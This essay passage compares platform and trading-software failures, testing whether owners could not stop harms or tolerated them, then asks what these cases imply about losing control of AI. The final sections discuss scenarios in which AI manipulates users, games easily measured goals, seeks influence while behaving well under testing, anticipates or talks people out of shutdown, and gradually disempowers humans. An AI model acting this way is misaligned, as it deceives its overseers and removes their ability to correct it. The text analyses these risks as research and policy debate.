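### Money and effort

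One test is whether the owner bears the loss. Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute, so it clearly wanted its router to stop. YouTube and Meta earned money from some of the harm on their sites, which is a reason to suspect tolerance but doesn't show that they could have prevented the harm. The test can also miss owners who tolerate a harm to avoid a political fight rather than to make money.

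Another test is whether the harm fell when the owner spent more on stopping it. Facebook found much more hate speech in Myanmar once it started hiring reviewers in earnest. During the 2020 American election, Twitter put click-through warnings on 456 prominent tweets that broke its election rules. About half of the views of those tweets came after the warning went up, according to a staff draft by the January 6th Committee (2023), which investigated the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. In election week, when Twitter had the most people working on this, the share was over 80%.

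This test can mislead because owners tend to spend more after a crisis, when the harm may be about to fall anyway. Suppose a site has 100 abusive posts in one month, 90 in the next and 250 in the third, then hires reviewers and has 110 in the fourth. The number might have fallen as far without the reviewers.

Checking whether the harm came back when the effort stopped is useful. Banned ads' share of Meta's revenue from China fell by about half while a special team worked on them, then climbed most of the way back after Meta disbanded the team. A harm that was fading by itself would be unlikely to return at that point. But an outside event may increase the harm at the same time, and if the harm stays low, the effort may still have worked, since the offenders may have left for good.

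### Rivals, refusals and pressure

If rivals prevent more harm under similar conditions, the owner probably could too. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused requests that Grok accepted, so other developers evidently knew how to refuse them. But conditions are rarely the same. Fraudsters prefer large sites, and a rival may have few offenders because they have moved to the site in question.

An owner also shouldn't be excused just because its rivals are equally bad. In 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Most tugs had none, but the court said a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

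Evidence that the owner rejected a known way to reduce the harm is a stronger sign of tolerance, because it shows that the owner knew what it could do. But large companies reject proposals every week, often for good reasons, and after a disaster somebody can usually find a rejected proposal that would have prevented it. The reason for the refusal matters most. Refusing a filter because it would silence thousands of innocent people is different from refusing it because it would cut revenue, and companies have an obvious motive to give the first reason in public.

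Sometimes a law or an advertiser boycott gets an owner to do what it had resisted. In February 2019, YouTube turned off comments on most videos of children, about a week after Disney, Nestlé and others had paused their advertising. In September 2026, a porn site introduced age checks as Ofcom (2026) fined its provider £700,000 for not having them. Both companies evidently had the means already. But an owner may comply mainly for show, as when Meta cleared scam ads from the searches that Japanese regulators were likely to run. It may also comply by giving up something valuable, which shows only that it had a blunt way to stop the harm.

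Internal documents are the best evidence of what an owner knew and why it acted, but they are easy to misread. Leakers and journalists choose which pages the public sees. Employees who want a bigger budget may exaggerate a problem, and the people who write warnings often don't make the decisions. A company that studies its failures carefully will have more embarrassing documents than one that never looked.

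### Facebook's emergency measures in 2020

Around the American presidential election of 3 November 2020, Facebook switched a set of restraints on, off and partly on again within four months. Its staff had prepared 63 of these "break the glass" measures. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, studied how false posts spread during this period, and pieced together the dates of the measures from leaks and press reports:

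| Measure | On | Off | On again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit each user to 100 group invitations | 15 October | Early to mid-December | No date known |
| Freeze comments in groups with much hate speech | 21 October | 1 December | 6 January |
| Show likely incitement to fewer people | 26 October | 3 December | 6 January |
| Show claims of voter fraud to fewer people | 5 November | 30 November | 6 January |
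| Show posts by repeat sharers of false stories to fewer people | 5 November | 3 December | 14 January |
| Favour more reliable news publishers | 7 November | 10 December | 13 January |

Facebook also automatically deleted suspect posts at lower confidence levels than usual, before anyone had reviewed them (Rosen, 2021, *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*). In doing so, it accepted more false alarms.

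González-Bailón and colleagues, who included Meta employees, had data on about a billion posts that American adults shared between July 2020 and January 2021. Of the posts with at least 100 shares, fact-checkers had rated about 114,000 false. These drew roughly 50 million views a day in early July and almost none just before the election. Views jumped the day after the vote, fell in late November, and rose again in December as Facebook lifted the measures.

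The evidence doesn't clearly show that the harm returned because the effort stopped. Views had been falling since July, three months before the first emergency measures, so those measures can't explain the whole decline. The researchers think Facebook was tightening its moderation generally. Views then jumped after the vote, while many measures were in force. A separate system for restricting high-profile posts also broke in early November, and engineers did not notice until mid-January. Meanwhile, it let through 3,100 widely shared posts that Facebook should have deleted or labelled, which may explain part of the rise in December.

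González-Bailón and colleagues still consider changes in moderation the simplest explanation, though they say their data cannot prove causation. They report that Meta refused to give them details of the measures, saying that publicity could make them less effective in future.

The measures also complicated another study that academics did with Meta. From late September to late December 2020, Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed instead of Facebook's ranked feed. Users who kept the ranked feed saw 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the study had not reported the emergency measures, which changed the ranked feed during the experiment. They found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

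If the measures caused that whole fall, were in place throughout the experiment and affected only the ranked feed, the ordinary ranked feed would have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content instead of 41%. The true adjustment is probably smaller, because the experiment began weeks before the election. The journal *Science*, which had published the experiment, added an editorial about the problem but saw no need for a correction at the time, and Meta said it had been open with the researchers, according to Slashdot.

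Bagchi and colleagues' result is also hard to reconcile with the rise in December. They found that the untrustworthy share stayed low until March, although Facebook had lifted many of the measures by mid-December. The two results may both be right, because Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news sites, while most of the false posts in the larger study came from ordinary users and often contained no link. Together they support the view that Facebook could reduce the spread of false posts, but they don't show exactly how much the emergency measures contributed.

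Rosen says Facebook turned measures off gradually as warning signs, such as spikes in reported posts, returned to earlier levels, and that it kept many until the inauguration. Facebook rolled back at least 34 of the 63, according to the committee's draft. An internal spreadsheet described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) lists as many as 22. Many of the measures slowed Facebook's growth, and Frances Haugen, the former employee who released the documents, accused the company of putting growth first.

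The committee's investigators had expected to find that too. In Just Security's *Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation*, they report little direct evidence of it and say resistance to bold action was more often political. Facebook's leaders feared that stricter rules would mostly affect right-wing media and anger Republican politicians. The draft was never an official finding, but its conclusion is more credible because the investigators had expected a different one.

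Rosen's account of a careful withdrawal is hard to reconcile with a staff finding that Facebook had switched off three measures too early by mistake, including the freeze on comments in hateful groups. The company decided not to restore them, partly because the error was "not likely to be obvious". But it restored the freeze on 6 January, the day of the attack, so it could evidently do so quickly.

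Rosen calls it "absurd" to blame the attack on how Facebook handled these measures. The people who broke into the Capitol were certainly responsible for doing so, but whether Facebook could have slowed the movement beforehand is a separate question. In the biggest "Stop the Steal" groups, which claimed the election had been stolen, 137 people had invited 67% of the members. The limit of 100 invitations was aimed at this behaviour and would have inconvenienced few other users, but Facebook lifted it in December.

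Facebook was partly unprepared, because it had no rule against false claims that the election was illegitimate. Fortune (2021) reported that an internal review concluded staff had concentrated on individual violations and missed the wider network. But the company also gave up measures it had already built while its staff were still warning about the groups, and tolerance explains that part of the harm better than inability does.

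### How the law judges effort

*Edwards v National Coal Board*, an English case of 1949, concerned a miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed. The mine's owner had to keep such roads secure unless it could prove that this was not "reasonably practicable", as CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains. Lord Justice Asquith ruled that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner could omit a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it required was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Timber already supported half of the section that collapsed, and supporting the rest would have cost little compared with the danger.

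The word "grossly" favours safety because it requires an owner to take some precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. How much more is unclear. SHP, a British health and safety magazine, notes that the case law is ambiguous and that *Edwards* was a claim for compensation, not a prosecution.

If the test governed Meta's advertising, which it does not, the result would depend heavily on which losses a judge counted. Meta's staff estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost $2 billion, plus up to $7.9 billion a year in lost revenue. If verification removed 29% of the higher-risk scam ads, which earn Meta $7 billion a year, about $2 billion of the lost revenue would be fraudsters' money, which a judge might well refuse to count as a sacrifice. That would leave up to $5.9 billion a year in lost revenue, plus the cost of the checks.

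If victims lose $1 for every $1 that fraudsters spend on ads, verification would save them $2 billion a year, and Meta's sacrifice would be about three times that. If they lose $3, verification would save them $6.1 billion, which is more than Meta's sacrifice. Under the rule in *Edwards*, Meta would have to prove that its sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so it could not win just because nobody knew how much victims lose.

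Newer platform laws use a vaguer standard of proportionality. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks, with regard to users' rights. The European Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which outsiders need for several of the tests above.

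In 2026, the Commission turned to platform design. In July, it objected to features of Facebook and Instagram such as infinite scrolling and autoplay (MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026)). In November, it told TikTok to change its feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). In December, it issued a preliminary finding that Meta had not done enough to detect fake accounts created to post scam ads in bulk, Xinhua reports.

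Britain's Online Safety Act also requires measures proportionate to the risk and to the company's size and capacity. Ofcom publishes codes of recommended measures, and a company that follows them counts as having met the corresponding duties. This is fairer to owners than a general duty to do enough, because they can see in advance which measures the regulator expects. The approach works only if Ofcom keeps the codes up to date. In November 2026, Ofcom strengthened its rules on child sexual abuse material (Ofcom, *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

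Regulators can also obtain evidence that outsiders would otherwise see only if someone leaked it. X now reports to Ofcom every quarter on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terrorist content, and submitted its first report in October (Ofcom, 2026).

### Objections to the tests

Owners can fairly object that they are being judged in hindsight, which was also Knight's best defence. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), Lord Jauncey addressed this by holding that a court must consider how likely the danger was to occur. The cost of a control should be compared with the risk as the owner could have estimated it beforehand. The objection is strong for Facebook in Myanmar in 2012, but weak for Citigroup's London desk in 2022, because the New York desk had for nine years used the limit that London lacked.

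A second complaint is that adversaries adapt. When Facebook deleted "Stop the Steal" groups, organisers rebuilt them from backup groups prepared in advance. Adaptation can explain why a harm persists or returns while the owner works as hard as before, but it is a poor explanation for a harm that returns just after the owner has cut back. A measure that experts can get around may also still stop many other people, as with Tornado Cash's website.

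Critics of platforms often underestimate how much speech is lost to measures against harm. Facebook's lower threshold in 2020 must have removed or hidden some innocent posts, but nobody outside the company knows how many. Those posts count as sacrifices in Asquith's comparison, even though users bear the loss. But an owner that relies on this argument should be able to estimate how many innocent posts a measure would affect, and should have considered narrower measures, such as the limit on invitations.

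Sometimes a measure only moves the harm. If a platform blocks 100 frauds and 40 of them succeed on another site, it has prevented 60. Blocking them is still worth doing unless nearly all of them move, or they move somewhere worse. Regulators have a similar problem with whole websites. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, explains that a site may block British users or go offline to escape an order and then easily return. Other sites reappear as copies at new addresses, and fines are hard to collect from foreign companies with no assets in Britain.

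Inability is hardest to tell from tolerance when an owner avoids finding out what it could do. Researchers call this strategic ignorance. In an experiment published in 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let people either take $6 and give a stranger $1, or take $5 and give the stranger $5. When participants could see both people's payments, 74% chose the equal split. In another version, they saw only their own payment but could click a button to reveal the stranger's for free. Nearly half did not click, and only 38% of those facing the same choice as before picked the equal split.

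The experiment tested small groups of students playing for a few dollars, so its results may not apply to companies. But it suggests that some people who would act fairly if they knew the consequences will avoid learning them. A company has further reason to avoid learning them, since anything it writes down may end up in court. After Meta cut back its measures against misinformation in 2025, Lazer and his co-authors complained that it had not invited further independent research into the effects.

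Judging owners mainly by their internal documents punishes the ones that looked for harm. It would be fairer to treat missing measurements as evidence against an owner that had been warned of the harm and could have measured it cheaply. *Edwards* had a similar effect by putting the burden of proof on the mine's owner. The Digital Services Act goes further by requiring risk reports, but an owner can file one and still omit the main danger, as X did when it left out Grok.

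### The cases compared

The verdicts below are judgements based on public evidence. Some cases have two verdicts because the owner could stop one part of the harm but not another.

| Case | Evidence from the tests | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Twitter, 2022 | Simulated extra reviewers prevented most engagement at a modest cost | Tolerated harm, probably | Proof that reviewers could not have reached posts in time |
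| Knight Capital | It bore the loss; another of its groups had an automatic shutdown | Unpreparedness | A memo accepting the risk |
| The E-mini's fall, 2010 | A five-second pause came just before the recovery | Blunt stop, used | Evidence that prices would have recovered anyway |
| Citigroup | It bore the loss; its New York desk had the missing limit | Unpreparedness | Proof that London rejected the limit over cost |
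| Christchurch video | Facebook blocked most known copies; audio matching was unfinished | Strict inability for new versions; unpreparedness for many ordinary recordings | A count of copies by determined evaders |
| Children's videos on YouTube, 2017 | Mass removals followed press reports | Unpreparedness | Proof that managers had refused to act sooner |
| YouTube Kids from 2018 | A version with only verified channels existed but was optional | Tolerated harm | Evidence that the open version was as safe |
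| YouTube's recommendations of videos of children, 2019 | It declined a known lever, citing lost traffic for creators | Blunt stop, declined | Proof that its own lost revenue decided the matter |
| AI-generated children's videos | YouTube acted on channels that the press named | Tolerated harm of unknown size | Studies finding little harm |
| Facebook in Myanmar | Detection rose once it hired reviewers | Unpreparedness, increasingly hard to excuse | A decision not to hire because of cost |
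| Facebook's ranking fault | Engineers searched for months; hiding all affected accounts was possible | Blunt stop, declined | Proof that a routine check would have caught the fault |
| Google Photos | Google removed the labels | Blunt stop, used | Proof that it had a reliable repair |
| Amazon's hiring tool | Amazon abandoned it | Blunt stop, used | Proof that recruiters had relied on its ratings |
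| OpenAI's flattering model | It had no specific test, but withdrew the update within days | Unpreparedness | Proof that it had measured the problem before release |
| Grok's images of real people | Rivals refused the same plain requests | Tolerated harm | Proof that similar filters had failed on Grok |
| The Morris worm | Its author had built in no way to stop it | Unpreparedness | Proof that he expected it to overload machines |
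| The DAO | Its creators could not correct the code | Unpreparedness | Proof that they knew of the mistake before launch |
| Tornado Cash | Its founders had given up control of the pools but kept the website | Strict inability for the pools after 2020; tolerated harm through the website | Data showing that the website made no difference |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Withdrawing it left existing copies working | Strict inability after release; unpreparedness before | Proof that Runway foresaw the abuse |
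| Scam ads on Meta | The harm fell and returned; staff cited lost revenue | Tolerated harm | A controlled test showing that the rejected measures would have failed |
| Facebook after the 2020 election | It dropped working measures, then restored some in a day | Tolerated harm in part | Meta's figures for each measure's effects and mistakes |

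## What these cases show about losing control of AI

Some writers on AI risk cite the platforms' troubles to argue that if companies cannot control the fairly simple software they already run, they have little chance of controlling far more capable AI. These writers make two assumptions that could be wrong: that the companies tried to control their software and failed, and that software gets harder to control as it becomes more capable.

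### Who makes the argument

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell considers software that chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible. He argues that it does better by changing people than by showing them what they already like, because people with extreme views click more predictably. He holds such software partly responsible for a revival of fascism, though he thinks it isn't particularly intelligent, and he asks readers to "imagine what a really intelligent algorithm would be able to do."

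This requires software that gets fewer clicks now in order to get more later. Suppose a woman clicks on 10 posts a day. The software steers her towards angrier posts for a month, during which she clicks on only 8 a day, but afterwards she clicks on 15. Over twelve 30-day months, that makes 5,190 clicks instead of 3,600. A program trained to maximize only the chance of the next click would never steer her this way, because it would lose clicks in the first month, but one trained to maximize clicks over the whole year might.

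Nobody outside the companies knows how often this happens. Russell said in a World Economic Forum podcast interview that the companies keep the relevant data to themselves and that the public evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. His claim that the software has learned to manipulate people is based on mathematical models. He also worked on a Berkeley-led study that found some recommenders shift users' preferences, according to CITRIS, a University of California research institute. The same team proposed a way for companies to choose recommenders that interfere less, so owners may be able to reduce the harm even if Russell is right about it.

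A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes but doubts that today's systems do, because changing what people want is difficult and a company probably gains more by showing them what they would already click on. Someone replied that Facebook had at least experimented with a training method that can plan ahead, using it to decide which notifications to send.

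Narayanan argues in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that many harms people blame on either software or human nature come from both. For example, American politicians became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. An owner would therefore have to control more than the software that spreads rude posts.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, gives a different argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thinks machine learning will make it much easier to pursue easily measured goals than the goals people actually care about. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging reports, and a system trained to reduce the number of reports may learn to discourage them. In his scenario, people at first notice such problems and choose better measures. Later the systems become too complex for people to correct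 unaided, and eventually millions of automated systems pursuing simple goals work against any large attempt to fix the problem.

Meta's staff did something similar by hand when they cleared scam ads from the searches that Japanese regulators were likely to run. But Christiano says only that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying or other familiar institutional failures. He doesn't infer future failures from present ones. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that his argument depends on machine learning favouring easily measured goals much more strongly than human institutions already do. The platform cases can't show whether it will, because people both chose the measures and gamed them.

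*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of this work, companies and governments will have less reason to care what people want, even if no AI ever seizes power. The paper cites recommendation software as an early example of automated systems making content more addictive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress. They do, but progress so far has given little reason to expect an interruption.

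### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of. They compare it to electricity and the internet, and think that controlling it doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains why. AI does harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which gives companies, regulators and users many chances to intervene. Many limits on an AI system lie outside it, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of giving it the goals its owner intends. They say controlling AI does not even seem "particularly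 hard".

Owners in the platform cases had many chances to intervene, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but left some unused for years. Even an easy control doesn't help if nobody has installed it, as at Knight Capital. The journalist Derek Thompson observes that on the "normal technology" view, we should expect some chaos over safety before regulation catches up. That is less reassuring if the first serious accident could be very large.

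Other critics doubt that future AI will resemble past technology. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes very rapid progress, replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes, among other things, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that AI may differ in kind from earlier inventions even if its effects arrive gradually.

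Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they may eventually have to revise parts of their framework, and they decline to predict what lies beyond the world they describe. Scam ads and trading errors can't settle this dispute because both sides could explain them in the same way.

### Why persistence proves little

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. For two explanations of a harm, inability and tolerance, it is:

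odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the owner is unable ÷ chance of the evidence if the owner tolerates the harm)

In an invented example, a harm lasts for years 90% of the time if its owner is unable to stop it and 80% of the time if the owner tolerates it. A reader starts out thinking the two explanations are equally likely. When she learns that the harm has lasted for years, she should multiply her odds that the owner is unable to stop it by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, which hardly changes them.

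She then learns that the harm fell by half when the owner made an effort and returned when the effort stopped. If the owner was unable to reduce the harm, this would take a coincidence, so she gives it a probability of 0.05. If the owner could reduce it but didn't want to keep paying, she gives it a probability of 0.5. The odds move tenfold towards tolerance:

| What the reader knows | Chance if unable | Chance if tolerated | Odds of inability to tolerance | Probability of inability |
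|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The harm lasted for years | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 to 1 | 53% |
| It also halved under effort and then returned | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.11 to 1 | 10% |

A reader who began at 9 to 1 odds that the owner was unable to stop the harm would end at about even odds. This result applies only to the half of the harm that went away, since the owner may really have been unable to stop the rest. The example also leaves out unpreparedness, which would need its own column.

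Adding more cases of lasting harm does little to show whether owners were unable or unwilling to stop it, because people mostly hear about harms that lasted. If journalists wrote only about those, every reported case would involve a lasting harm under either explanation, and a reader could go through a hundred cases without learning which was right.

Proof that a company tolerated a harm is weak evidence about whether companies could control more capable AI, because a company that tolerates a harm is not doing all it can to stop it. Meta's scam ads may involve more money than any other platform case, but they are weak evidence about what Meta could do if it tried its hardest. They are better evidence about how hard a company will try when success costs it revenue, which is a separate reason to worry.

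### Where the comparison breaks down

In the platform and trading cases, any opposition to the owners came from people, not from the software. Fraudsters bought stolen accounts, and some uploaders edited the Christchurch video to get past filters. Neither the filters nor Knight's router, which was running old code, had aims that conflicted with their owners'. By Russell's own account, even the recommenders that worry him have no information about people beyond a history of clicks.

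The software also did not resist correction. When OpenAI replaced its flattering version of ChatGPT, the old version didn't try to stay in use. The Morris worm comes closest to an exception because it kept copying itself onto machines that reported already having a copy. But a person had written that rule, and the worm could not create a new one when administrators fixed the flaws it used.

Christiano fears that training could produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such systems would behave well as long as good behaviour gained them influence, so doing well in tests would not prove them safe. He imagines military leaders ordering automated forces to act and finding that nothing happens, a situation unlike any that the owners in these cases faced.

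Most of the owners also had an off switch, whether or not they used it. YouTube could turn off comments, and xAI could withdraw Grok's image editor. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI, warns that a kill switch is a comfort "only while machines remain fallible". A superintelligent system might predict an attempt to switch it off, or persuade people not to try.

These differences all suggest that a capable AI with aims of its own would be harder to control than a filter or a router. Companies that failed at the easier task wouldn't necessarily fail at the harder one, because many of them weren't doing their best, and an owner might try much harder to control a system that threatened the owner as well as the public. Knight, however, hadn't prepared even though its router threatened the company's survival as well as other traders' money.

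More capable software can also make control easier. Language models have let platforms catch more harmful posts with fewer mistakes, because the owners wanted accurate decisions and the better models made them. Russell, in the World Economic Forum interview, describes the opposite pattern, in which "the better the AI, the worse the outcome". Both can be true if capability helps when a system pursues the goal its owner intends and does damage when it pursues a different one. The outcome then depends on how often companies will get the goal right, which counts of missed posts or fraudulent ads don't measure.

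### What may carry over

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), intervening lets people keep control only if they have enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop it. Owners of much simpler systems have lacked each of these.

Knight's staff had little time to respond, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that financial markets may eventually move too fast for people to take part at all. Owners can deal with speed by setting automatic limits in advance, but only for dangers they have thought of. A broker can limit the value of its trades, but an AI system that does many different jobs has no equally obvious number to limit.

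Owners may also be unable to understand their own systems. Facebook's engineers spent months looking for a fault in software they had written and could inspect. Trained models are harder to understand, and the people who use them may also come to understand less of the work. In a talk published as *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said the most likely danger was a world in which very few people understood the most important fields. A manager in that world could still approve or reject an AI's proposals, but would have little basis for choosing.

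Dependence makes a blunt stop more expensive. Imagine a supermarket chain that lets AI order its stock and suspects a fault that would cost $100 million if it is real. In the first year, the staff who used to place the orders are still there, and switching to them for a week costs $100,000. Five years later they have left, and switching off the AI would mean $20 million in lost sales. If switching off would prevent the whole loss, it makes sense whenever

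chance that the fault is real > cost of stopping ÷ loss if it is real

In the first year, the chain should stop if its managers think the fault has more than a 0.1% chance of being real. After five years, it should stop only if that chance exceeds 20%. The managers are as careful as before and the off switch still works, but they now have good reason to run a risk 200 times as large.

Facebook's critics in Myanmar felt a similar pressure and opposed closing the site because much of the country relied on it. Christiano argued on the podcast AXRP (2021) that if people hand enough of the world's work to systems more powerful than themselves, they will have no other way to get it done, and the systems could stop them from reversing the change. The supermarket could avoid its smaller version of the problem by keeping a few trained staff and practising without the AI each year. But a manager looking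 for savings would be tempted to cut this yearly expense, since the supermarket might never need the backup.

Of these cases, irreversible releases apply most directly to losing control of AI, because they have already happened with AI. A developer that published the weights of a far more dangerous model would be no more able to undo the release than Runway was with Stable Diffusion.

### Is tolerance a kind of lost control?

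A company that could stop a harm but chooses not to may have less control than it seems to. Russell's interview suggests a reason. When software earns a great deal, people in the company come under pressure not to change it, so the software is "in some sense protected" by the business around it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that, across whole economies, companies that insist on close human oversight may lose customers to companies that don't, and leaders who resist handing decisions to AI will eventually be replaced by leaders who accept it. Each decision would look voluntary, even though anyone who chose differently would soon lose the power to decide.

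One can reply that this is an ordinary conflict of interest among people. Meta's shareholders gain from some advertisements that hurt other people, executives side with the shareholders, and the software does roughly what they want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as relative, so one group can have it in a situation where another has lost it, and the same case can be both a conflict of interest and a loss of control. By that standard, Facebook's users in Myanmar lacked control over what the site spread, even though Facebook had plenty of control over it. The paper also holds that people can lose control to AI far less capable than superintelligence, and that this has been possible for a long time.

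The two explanations predict different behaviour when somebody proposes a law. In this example, two rival platforms each earn 100 from business as usual. Cleaning up costs a platform 5, and if only one cleans up, it also loses 10 in business to the other. In the second row below, the owner also values a clean site enough to give up 10 for it.

| What the owner cares about | Both clean up | Neither does | It cleans up alone | Only its rival does |
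|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 95 | 100 | 85 | 110 |
| Profit and a clean site | 105 | 100 | 95 | 110 |

In both rows, an owner does better by not cleaning up, whatever its rival does. The owners in the second row would each prefer that both clean up, but each would do worse by cleaning up alone, so they should welcome a law that binds both. The owners in the first row prefer things as they are and should oppose such a law.

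Meta's staff worked to avoid a law in Japan that would have made the company verify its advertisers, which looks more like the first row. Google had also verified most of its advertisers without losing its business to Meta, so competition did not make verification impossible. Neither fact is conclusive, because a trapped company might still oppose a law that was badly written or left out some of its rivals, and Google may have found verification cheaper. But this evidence suggests that Meta's leaders had more freedom than the argument from competition implies.

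A national law can bind two platforms in the same market, but nobody can easily bind AI developers in rival countries. *What failure looks like* predicts that a state that really slows down will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Narayanan and Kapoor expect races to stay within particular industries, where regulators can deal with them. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, they contrast self-driving cars, where the market can reward safety, with social media, where it does not. Passengers can avoid a company whose cars crash, but Meta loses very little when a fraud victim leaves Facebook.

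The dispute affects the choice of remedy. If owners are unwilling to act, the threat of fines can work, as it did on Meta in Taiwan. If competition traps them, they need rules that bind their rivals too. If the software is beyond anyone's control, neither fines nor rules will help without technical research. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies enriched by AI may use their money to shape the rules, and that governments that no longer depend on their citizens' work may have little reason to stop them. Taiwan's government still depends on its citizens' work, so its success with Meta doesn't test that prediction.
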